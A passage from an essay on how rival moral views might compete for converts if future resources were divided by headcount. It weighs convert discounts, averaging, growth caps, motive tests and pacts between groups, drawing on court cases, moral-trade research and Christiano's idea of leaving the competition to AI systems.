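If a convert counts as half a person, the rule has to specify what happens to the other half. Suppose views A and B have 50 adherents each, and ten people move from B to A and count at half weight. A's weighted count is then 50 + 5 = 55.

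If the other half of each convert's weight stays with B, B has 40 + 5 = 45, and the split is 55 to 45. If that half counts for neither side, B has only 40 and the total falls to 95, so A gets 57.9% and B gets 42.1%. Even if converts counted for nothing, A would still gain by taking them from B, because it would have 50 of the remaining 90, or 55.6%.

When the missing weight vanishes, a group that already has a fraction a of the total gains

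w + a × (1 − w)

times as much from each convert as it would without a discount. With w at a quarter, a tiny sect keeps about 25% of the usual gain, a group with half of humanity keeps 62.5%, and a group with 90% keeps 92.5%. The discount would barely restrain the largest view. A third group would also gain whenever the total shrank, so it would have reason to encourage the other two to raid each other.

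Tennessee's old election law, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dunn v. Blumstein* (1972), treated recent movers in two ways. A voter who changed counties within 90 days of an election voted in the old county. Someone who arrived from another state had to wait a year to vote in Tennessee, and might have no vote anywhere in the meantime.

Leaving the weight with the old view does more to discourage a race, but it is hard on the convert. If an honest argument persuaded the dentist five years ago, three-quarters of her share would go to pleasure, which she no longer believes in. Trustees could hold that part until she had been a worshipper for 20 years and then release it to worship. But the worshippers would then still get her full share, and a 20-year delay would do little to deter a group with plans for the next billion years.

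### Which conversions does it filter out?

A discount makes it more expensive to buy converts. Suppose again that people will register under another view for $80 a year, and that the missing weight stays with their old view. A sect that pays someone for t years spends $80 × t and gets t / 20 of that person's 2.5 galaxies. That is $640 per galaxy, compared with $32 when one payment just before a known date was enough.

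The discount also gives very little weight to fads and protests. If Iceland had taken a count a month after its 3,100 Zuists signed up, they would have had the weight of about 13 people. Anyone who changed their mind after talking to a chatbot and changed it back within the year would also count for very little.

Conversions that last would still eventually count in full, and people can believe a lie for decades. If a fake miracle convinced the dentist, she would count as a full worshipper after 20 years, and by then she might have taught her children about the miracle. Copts who converted to escape the poll tax would also have counted in full if they lived another 20 years. Groups would also have a strong reason to raise children in their view, because someone who has never held another view isn't a convert and counts in full from the start.

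Discounting recent converts also reduces the say of people who change their minds for good reasons. In 1787 a small committee in London began a campaign against the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Someone the campaigners persuaded in 1797 would still have counted as only half an adherent when the ban passed.

New views lose the most, because nobody has grown up in them. If a new view won over 30% of humanity at a steady pace during the ten years before a count, its adherents would have an average weight of one quarter. It would get 7.5% of the future, and the other 22.5% would go to the views those people had given up. An old religion whose members nearly all grew up in it would lose almost nothing.

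### Newcomers, shareholders and oil money

Governments have often made newcomers wait before they could vote. In June 1970 James Blumstein moved to Nashville to teach law at Vanderbilt University. On 1 July he tried to register to vote, but Tennessee required a year's residence in the state and three months' in the county. The state argued that the wait would stop outsiders from moving in temporarily to swing an election and would give new residents time to learn about local issues. One could defend a convert discount similarly, as protection against hired converts and people who don't yet understand what they have joined.

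The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Blumstein by six votes to one. The majority reasoned that anyone willing to lie about being a resident could also lie about having lived there for a year, so the rule stopped only honest newcomers. Officials could check driving licences and compare voter lists with other places, and 30 days was long enough for that. The majority also found the rule a poor test of knowledge, because it let long-term residents vote even if they knew nothing about the issues and excluded newcomers who had learned about them. It added that the state could not exclude people because they might still have the outlook of the region they came from. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, arguing that any line shuts out some responsible people, as a minimum voting age does.

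Blumstein would soon have qualified to vote in every later election, but a convert who had only a quarter of a say in a permanent division of the universe would never get a full say. People also have far more reason to cheat in such a division than in a county election, so the comparison doesn't settle whether a wait is justified.

Alaska's scheme was much closer to a convert discount. In 1980 its legislature decided to share some of the income from its oil wealth among adult residents, at $50 for each year they had lived there since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had been there since statehood would receive $1,050. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the scheme, and this time Burger wrote the majority opinion.

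Burger distinguished the payments from waiting periods, whose stated purpose was to confirm that people were genuine residents. Nobody doubted that Alaska's newcomers were. The state wanted to reward longer-term residents for their past contributions, but the court didn't accept this as a legitimate purpose. Burger warned that if Alaska could do this, states could divide their citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes".

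By this reasoning, a convert discount is easier to defend as a test of sincerity than as a reward for loyalty. But 20 years is a long time for such a test. A discount lasting two or three years would catch many of the short-lived changes of mind that chatbots cause, and would penalize sincere converts far less. It would miss some people who never meant it, such as the Zuists who were still on Iceland's register more than four years after joining, perhaps because they hadn't bothered to fill in another form.

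French company law rewards loyalty in order to give patient shareholders more power than speculators. Since 2014, listed companies have by default given two votes to each registered share that the same owner has held for two years. Someone who has held a share for 30 years gets no more votes from it than someone who has held it for two. The extra vote disappears when the owner sells, but heirs keep it.

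Shareholders can opt out by a two-thirds vote. In 2015 the French state, already a large shareholder in Renault, bought nearly 5% more of the company shortly before such a vote. The opt-out won a majority but fell short of two-thirds, so the state got its double votes. Groups competing for converts would similarly fight over how long recent converts should count for less, since established groups would want a long discount and growing groups a short one or none.

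### Proving what someone used to believe

A discount works only if officials know what people used to believe. If they ask, the dentist can say she has always been a worshipper, just as Tennessee's fraudulent voters could lie about when they arrived.

India has already run into this difficulty. Under a 2025 law, only someone who can show that they have practised Islam for at least five years may create a waqf, which in Muslim law is a permanent gift of property for a religious or charitable purpose. In *In re the Waqf Amendment Act 2025*, the Supreme Court provisionally found this requirement reasonable, because somebody might convert just to put property beyond the reach of creditors. But it suspended the requirement in September 2025, because the government had provided no way of checking how long a person had practised Islam.

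The requirement doesn't mention converts, so lifelong Muslims would have to prove their practice too. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Weaponising Reform* calls it a "loyalty test" that gives bureaucrats a say over people's religious identity without preventing fraud. The court will hear the full challenge to the law in January 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity* (2026).

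Officials could start keeping a register of everyone's views now and apply the discount in 20 years. But if the register included names, landlords and governments could use it to find people to threaten, and secret declarations are supposed to prevent such threats.

Officials could avoid a register if the weight withheld from a convert's new view stayed with her old one. Someone who was a hedonist for 15 of the last 20 years and a worshipper for the last five would count as three-quarters of a hedonist and a quarter of a worshipper, which is the average of her views over the period. Officials could therefore take a secret count every year for 20 years and average the totals, without knowing who had converted. The results would differ somewhat from those of an individual discount, because people who died during the 20 years would still have some weight and people born during them would have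 less than full weight. Averaging would also slow the growth of views that grow because their adherents have children, which an individual discount wouldn't.

The UN bases each member country's contribution to its budget for 2025 to 2027 partly on national income averaged over three and six years, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. One unusually good or bad year therefore has a limited effect on what a country owes.

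### When suspicion of converts becomes hereditary

After massacres of Jews in 1391, tens of thousands of Spanish Jews became Christians, many of them to stay alive. In 1449 rebels who had taken control of Toledo barred Christians of Jewish descent from public office. Pope Nicholas V condemned the rule that same year. But over the next century and a half, many of Spain's religious orders, colleges and cathedrals adopted "purity of blood" statutes, which required applicants to show that they had no Jewish or Muslim ancestors. Investigators went to applicants' home villages and questioned their neighbours.

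A lifelong Christian whose great-grandparents had converted could still fail the test. Even the Jesuits, whose second leader had Jewish ancestry, adopted a ban in 1593. They relaxed it in 1608, limiting investigations to five generations. Some institutions demanded proof of purity into the nineteenth century.

These statutes arose from a dispute within one religion, in which old Christians competed with new ones for jobs. In a conversion race, the worshippers would want their converts to count in full, and the rival hedonists would insist that the converts were not real worshippers.

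The discount could still become hereditary through the converts' children. Suppose a hedonist couple converts and has a baby a year later. If the baby counts as a full worshipper, the remaining hedonists will complain that converts are avoiding the discount by having children. If the baby gets its parents' reduced weight, officials have begun to discount people for their ancestors' religion. It would be safer to forbid any inquiry into what a person's parents believed, though groups would still have a reason to recruit couples who want large families.

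### Capping growth instead

Another option is to limit how fast any view's share can rise, no matter who joins it or why. This requires an earlier count to measure growth from, but no information about individuals.

Suppose worshippers and hedonists each had 50% at the first count, and neither may gain more than five percentage points before the final one. Neither can then finish below 45%. In the example with 40 people open to persuasion, this guarantees each group the equivalent of 15 of them even if it spends nothing, so neither would accept a net gain of less than 15 units. Since the 40 people are worth 40 units in all, the two groups together can waste at most 10 units on average, compared with 20 without a cap.

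A cap would also slow a group that suddenly acquired much more persuasive software. But once the worshippers had reached 55%, even a convert won by an excellent argument would add nothing to their share. Groups could also evade the cap by splitting. If every view may gain five points, the worshippers could register as ten denominations and gain fifty. A cap proportional to a view's size would prevent that, but it would hold back small views. With a limit of 10% growth, a sect with 1% of humanity could rise only to 1.1%.

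The UN used to have such a cap, a "scheme of limits" on how much a country's share of the budget could change from one three-year period to the next. That was hard on countries whose economies had shrunk quickly, including former Soviet republics. In 1997 Kazakhstan complained that its share of 0.19% didn't reflect what it could afford, and supported phasing the limits out. The UN did so, and in 2024 the committee that advises it on the shares again agreed that the limits should not return.

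The UN kept its averages, however. An average also lags behind events, but it catches up once the years before the change drop out. A capped share can take much longer if the change is large. With a cap of five points per decade, a view that went from 10% to 60% of humanity would take a century to reach its full share. Averaging therefore seems the better way to dampen sudden changes.

### Judging how the conversion happened

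The date of a conversion is only a rough guide to how it came about. Officials could instead give the dentist full weight if an argument persuaded her, and none if she converted for $10,000, to avoid eviction, or because of a fake miracle. They would have to decide what counts as manipulation and find out what had happened to each convert.

Indian courts sometimes try to do this. India reserves some government jobs for members of the Scheduled Castes, groups that have historically suffered from untouchability. In Puducherry, only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can qualify. C. Selvarani, whose father came from one of these castes, applied for a reserved job as a clerk in 2015 and passed the written exam. Officials then refused her a caste certificate because they believed she was a Christian. She replied that she had always worshipped at Hindu temples.

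In *C. Selvarani v. The Special Secretary-cum-District Collector and Others* (2024), the Supreme Court of India accepted that no court can measure how deeply someone believes. But it thought a court could tell from the circumstances whether a claimed conversion was a means to some other end. Selvarani had been baptised as a baby, an official inquiry had found that she attended church regularly, and her family had not marked a return to Hinduism with any ceremony or public declaration. The court concluded that she was a Christian who claimed to be a Hindu only to get a job, and that giving her the Scheduled Caste certificate she wanted would be a "fraud on the Constitution".

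The judges' decision did not depend on how long ago anyone had converted. They looked at motive, which is closer to what matters, but some of the evidence was poor. Officials had put up notices in the woman's village asking what people knew about her religion. Four villagers backed a man who said she was a Christian, and four others backed her. She said the man was a political enemy of her brother. The judges also held it against her that she had never tried to cancel her baptism, which took place when she was less than three months old. A ceremony or public declaration would have helped her case, but a fraudster could easily arrange either.

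Nine years passed between Selvarani's application for a certificate and the final judgment. If 1% of humanity changed their views before a count, officials would have 80 million such cases. They could instead investigate a random sample of, say, 1,000 converts to each group, and reduce the weight of all that group's converts by the fraction of the sample who had taken bribes or yielded to threats. That would be practical, but it would penalise honest converts for what others had done. It would also give the hedonists a reason to hand out bribes in the worshippers' name.

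## Could rival groups agree not to compete for converts?

Officials can make recruiting less rewarding, but the worshippers and the hedonists could also agree to stop recruiting. Both lose from a conversion race unless one of them needs far fewer resources to persuade people than the other does. A pact could therefore leave both better off, but it would be difficult to get each side to keep its word.

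### The temptation to cheat

In the example with 100 people, each group has 30 committed adherents, and the other 40 people are open to persuasion. Suppose each group either spends 10 units on missionaries or spends nothing. After paying its missionaries, each group has this many units left:

| | Hedonists hold back | Hedonists recruit |
|---|---|---|
| **Worshippers hold back** | 50 each | Worshippers 30, hedonists 60 |
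| **Worshippers recruit** | Worshippers 60, hedonists 30 | 40 each |

The worshippers and the hedonists each finish 10 units better off by recruiting, whatever the other group does. Both therefore recruit and end up with 40 units each, although they would each have 50 if neither recruited. This is the prisoner's dilemma that worried Christiano and Tomasik.

If groups can choose how much to spend, the temptation to cheat is even greater. In the contest model, a group that faces no opposition can win all 40 people with a single leaflet, so a cheat would finish with almost 70 units. A pact that allowed a little recruiting might last longer than a complete ban. If each group could spend 2 units, both would finish with 48, while a cheat would do best by spending about 7 and would finish with 54. Cheating would gain it only 6 units instead of nearly 20, and the 40 people would still hear from both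 sides.

An agreement is also easier to sustain if officials hand out resources in many equal rounds. Suppose each group holds back until the other recruits, then recruits in every later round. With the table's numbers, a group that cheats gains 10 units once and loses 10 in each round that follows, so it gains overall only if the chance of another round is less than half. If officials instead use a single permanent count, there is no later round in which to punish cheating.

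### Cancelling out opposed spending

A pact also frees the money the groups would have spent fighting each other. In 2008 Toby Ord suggested, in a passage Tomasik quotes, that charities for and against gun control could take some of the funds that would otherwise cancel out and give them to a cause both support.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) illustrates the idea with an example of two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to one that supports it. They both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead. The bill's prospects stay about the same, and Oxfam gets money it wouldn't otherwise have had.

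The donations needn't be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could cancel $1,000 against Rebecca's donation and still give $9,000 to his own side. They also don't have to agree about whose charity is better. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well, each will see the two opposing $1,000 donations as equivalent to a single $500 donation to their own side. Both should then prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side.

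Two sects with recruitment budgets of $1 trillion each could agree to spend the combined $2 trillion on hospitals instead. If they were equally persuasive, their shares of the future would be the same as if they had competed for converts.

People have tried similar trades in politics. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones to swap votes. An appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal if no money changed hands. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to Democrats against donations to Republicans, send the matched money to charity, and pass on any surplus to the better-funded party. It never made a trade. Ord attributes this to legal questions left unresolved when the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether to approve the site. The political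 scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who’s Afraid of Moral Trade?*, reports instead that the commission did approve it and that the money ran out.

### Why such deals are rare

Tomasik suggests several reasons why opposed charities don't already agree to give up donations that offset each other. Each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or at least want to appear confident. A less effective charity may not want to admit that it should give up more than a dollar for each dollar its opponent gives up. Some donors give mainly to show which side they are on, so cancelling their donation would defeat its purpose. Opposed charities also often do work that their opponents don't cancel out. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides medical services as well as lobbying for abortion rights.

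This last point matters even more for missionaries. A worshipper may preach because God commands it, or because she thinks each convert escapes hell. If so, she won't think a hedonist's agreement to stop recruiting makes up for her own agreement to stop preaching, even if the two groups' shares of the galaxies stay the same.

Trust is another problem. In Ord's main example, Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return his friend Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust, and that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Paul himself may not know whether he would have. Receipts and inspections can help establish what someone did, but not what they would have done without the deal.

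In a conversion race, the worshippers might offer to cancel a 100,000-missionary campaign they never intended to run. They might also hire the missionaries only to win concessions for dismissing them. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks such behaviour is unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if the offers made things worse.

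What each side would get without a deal also affects what counts as a fair deal. Two equally persuasive groups would each finish a race with 40 units, so either might accept any deal that gave it more than 40. If the worshippers' costs were a third of the hedonists', the worshippers would refuse an even split, but a guaranteed split of 60 to 40 would leave each group 7.5 units better off than racing. A pact is possible even when one side has a large advantage, as long as the terms reflect that advantage. Because a more persuasive group can get better terms, both groups have a reason to buy persuasive software, or to pretend they have it, before they negotiate.

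### What Americans said about trading with the other side

To test whether ordinary people would accept such deals, Pelc asked 2,244 Americans in 2024 to imagine that they had $100 to give to a political cause and had met someone who planned to give $100 to the opposing one. They could agree to send both donations instead to a charity they had chosen, such as a children's hospital. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86% accepted, compared with 73% when they were pro-choice and pro-life.

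Pelc then tried to make the offer less attractive. Between 1 and 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, 2,139 Democrats and Republicans considered redirecting donations from their parties to public parks. About 83% still accepted, with rates of 78% among strong partisans and 88% among moderate ones. Acceptance rates were similar whether the other person was a moderate or a strongly committed opponent.

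In the earlier survey, 27% of those offered the party deal said their main concern was that they didn't trust Taylor to keep it, while 4% said it was that they would be betraying their beliefs. For the abortion deal, the figures were 23% and 12%. One attempt to make the deals seem normal backfired, as people who had just read that members of Congress trade votes were less willing to make a trade.

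These results are encouraging, but the survey respondents didn't have to give up any money and couldn't be cheated. In Pelc's own model, someone who cares more about their party than about parks does best by breaking the agreement once the other side has kept it. Missionaries may also be harder to persuade than the average American. In the November survey, atheists were more willing to trade than believers, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them.

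It is unclear whether trading would make opponents like each other more. The draft describing the experiments reports no statistically significant effect on tolerance, but Pelc's later summary of the research, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests there may be one.

### Letting AI systems do the competing

Christiano's 2021 proposal would let competition continue but keep it from affecting people's thinking. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who want time to work out what they value. They could pause their competition until they finish, but they would have to stop building factories as well as weapons, because anything one of them built in the meantime might be an advantage later. Christiano thought such a pause was a lot to ask.

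He preferred to "decouple" the two activities by leaving the competition to AI systems. Once Alice knew what she wanted, she would tell her AI how to use what it had gathered, and Bob would do the same. As the systems improved, Alice's own efforts would add so little that she would lose almost nothing by not competing herself.

This works only if Alice's AI does what she intends. If the best competitors were AI systems with goals of their own, she would have to choose between falling behind and empowering a system that would eventually compete with her. The future might then depend on which goals were easiest to give to an AI. Christiano thinks this should have nothing to do with how people settle their moral disagreements.

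Decoupling removes some reasons to fight, but groups would still have a reason to convert people. Suppose Alice's 2.5 galaxies are safe from theft and conquest. A missionary who persuades her still gains them, because she will order her AI to hand them over. Securing everyone's shares could even make missionary work more popular, since groups could no longer expand by force. Missionaries can also keep trying to persuade Alice until she decides what to do with her galaxies, even if that takes 50 years.

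Christiano admitted this weak point. Other people know things Alice doesn't, and their company helps keep her sane, but talking to them also lets Bob mislead her, choose which facts to mention, or play on her fears. Each would also have a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, either to manipulate the other or to avoid being fooled. That might push them to rely on AI systems before having good reason to trust them.

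He suggested two partial remedies. Alice and Bob could think separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they were ready. They could still trade in the meantime but couldn't really learn from each other. When they met, each would have to wonder whether the other had spent the time preparing to deceive them. They might show good faith by sharing detailed records of what they had done while apart.

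Separating rival groups would work much like setting a count date. If the hedonists and worshippers withdrew into closed communities for a century, neither could recruit from the other, but a hedonist might never hear a good argument for worship that would have convinced them. Both groups would also recruit as many people as they could before the separation began. Christiano similarly expected people with money for advertising, or with views that sound good in a shouting match, to use these advantages before any restrictions began.

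His other remedy is an agreement not to use certain kinds of manipulation and not to race to become smarter. This is close to a pact between missionaries and has the same problem with cheating. Christiano also worried that Alice and Bob would negotiate slowly while their AI systems competed quickly, so one might become far stronger before they reached a deal. They could agree in advance to divide resources later according to a prediction of the deal they would have made without knowing who was winning. That would keep some of the benefits of an early binding deal without rushing them into settling its terms.

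An older proposal, in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), similarly aimed to avoid giving people a motive to fight over a powerful AI's initial goals. It suggested that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. A worshipper who is sure that God exists should expect better-informed people to agree, and a confident hedonist should expect them to choose pleasure, so neither would need to seize the AI first. Counting the views people would hold after reflection could likewise make converting people today less valuable, provided that everyone trusted whoever worked out those views. A group would still have reason to fight if it doubted that its own view would survive reflection.

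### When losing a share matters less

Groups have less to fight over if they can get most of what they want from a modest share. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in it. If each side has an even chance of total victory, it can expect to get 50% of what it wants on average. Under a compromise, the welfarists might remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects the ecologists care about least, and leave the large animals and the variety of species. Each side might then get about 60% of what it wants.

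Suppose trade allows a view with a share s of the resources to achieve √s of everything it wants. A view with half the resources achieves 71%. The value of a little more is the derivative

1 / (2√s)

which is about 0.71 at a share of one half. For a linear view without such trades, it is always 1. In the example with 100 people, each group would therefore spend about 7.1 units on recruitment instead of 10.

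This wouldn't reduce competition in every case. The same formula gives 1.6 at a share of 10%, so a small sect would value another galaxy 1.6 times as much as it would on a linear view. And at the real scale, a group would still have reason to spend all its money on a galaxy that was worth 29% less to it.

Trade may do more to make groups willing to sign a pact. If the fraction of what a group wants that it achieves is the square root of its share, moving from a 50% share to 70% would gain it 13 percentage points, but falling to 30% would lose it 16. The group would therefore prefer a guaranteed 50% to an even gamble between 70% and 30%. A group whose achievement was proportional to its share would be indifferent.

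Linear views are harder to satisfy through trade. Forethought points out that one society could please both hedonists and people who value wisdom if its members were blissful and wise. But if each group needs a galaxy to be used in a very specific way to get the most value from it, a mixture may serve both badly. Even a perfect mixture could only double what two equal groups get, since each would benefit from the whole instead of half. On some views, a larger share matters even more. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable. They would rather take an even chance of controlling all the matter in the universe than accept half of it.

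Groups with linear views can still gain a great deal from an agreement if they share a goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each cares most about filling it with simulations of themselves, but they all value civilisations of happy people a thousandth as much. Acting alone, they would all choose the simulations. If they all agreed to fund happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than one galaxy of simulations.

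When rival groups pool their resources, the gain depends on the number of groups rather than the number of people. If two equal groups put everything into a shared good, both do better only if each values a galaxy used for that good more than half as much as a galaxy used for its own ends. With ten equal groups, the threshold falls to a tenth. A group that values only worship has no reason to join.

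Shared goods also make converts less valuable. If every group gave nine-tenths of its resources to happy civilisations, a hedonist who became a worshipper would move only 0.25 galaxies from pleasure to worship instead of 2.5. But each group would prefer the others to contribute, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can prevent this free-riding. A contract that requires everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, and if it requires only 90%, people may refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. People might even make themselves stop wanting the shared good so that nobody could expect them to contribute, as the worshippers could by dropping happiness from their doctrine.

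Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people for shared goods. Under a headcount rule, officials could set aside nine-tenths of the galaxies before dividing the rest. This would reduce the value of each convert by nine-tenths without anyone having to volunteer. The officials would need broad agreement on what the shared goods were. Forethought warns that people might also agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

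### Keeping the pact

A pact not to recruit needs a way to catch and punish cheats. Ord suggests that each side put money into escrow and lose it if it breaks the deal. In the table, cheating gains a group 10 units. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching the cheating group, the deposit must be worth more than 40 units, which is most of what the group would have under the pact. The deposit would have to be in galaxies, because no sum of money today would deter a group that expected to gain billions of galaxies. Even if superintelligence made contracts unbreakable, inspectors would still have to distinguish a secret campaign from believers talking to their neighbours.

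Instead of policing conversations, the worshippers and hedonists could sign a contract to split their combined resources evenly, however many adherents each has. If the worshippers then converted 20 hedonists, they would receive 70 units but have to give the hedonists 20. They would gain nothing, so they would have no reason to spend money on converting people. This works only if the groups receive the resources directly, because a convert with a personal endowment could refuse to hand over half of it. Like a frozen count, the contract would also leave the shares unchanged when good arguments win converts.

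Neither kind of pact binds groups that never signed. In 1901 several Protestant missions in the Philippines agreed to divide most of the islands among themselves to avoid competing for the same people. The Seventh-day Adventists, who arrived a few years later, didn't join. The pact also didn't protect the Catholic Church, whose members the missions hoped to convert. Similarly, if the worshippers and hedonists both stopped recruiting, a new sect could win all 40 undecided people with almost no effort and finish with more than either of them.

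The two groups could reserve the right to respond to the new sect, but a race among three equally persuasive groups would use about 27 units in total, compared with 20 for the original two. Or they could pay the sect to join the pact, but that would encourage people to found more sects in the hope of being paid, much as Ord's meat eater hopes that somebody will pay him to stop.

A group could also demand resources in return for not doing something it would otherwise have no reason to do. The hedonists might threaten to flood the world with fake miracles unless the worshippers gave them 5 units. Unlike a trade, a successful threat leaves the victim worse off than if the two sides had never met. Forethought worries that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Shared goods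 might add to the danger, because an extortionist could threaten one thing that many groups care about.

The groups could agree never to reward anyone for refraining from fraud or violence, and to base each group's share only on what it could win by honest persuasion. But a group that was good at intimidation and bad at argument could get more by making threats, so it would have little reason to sign.
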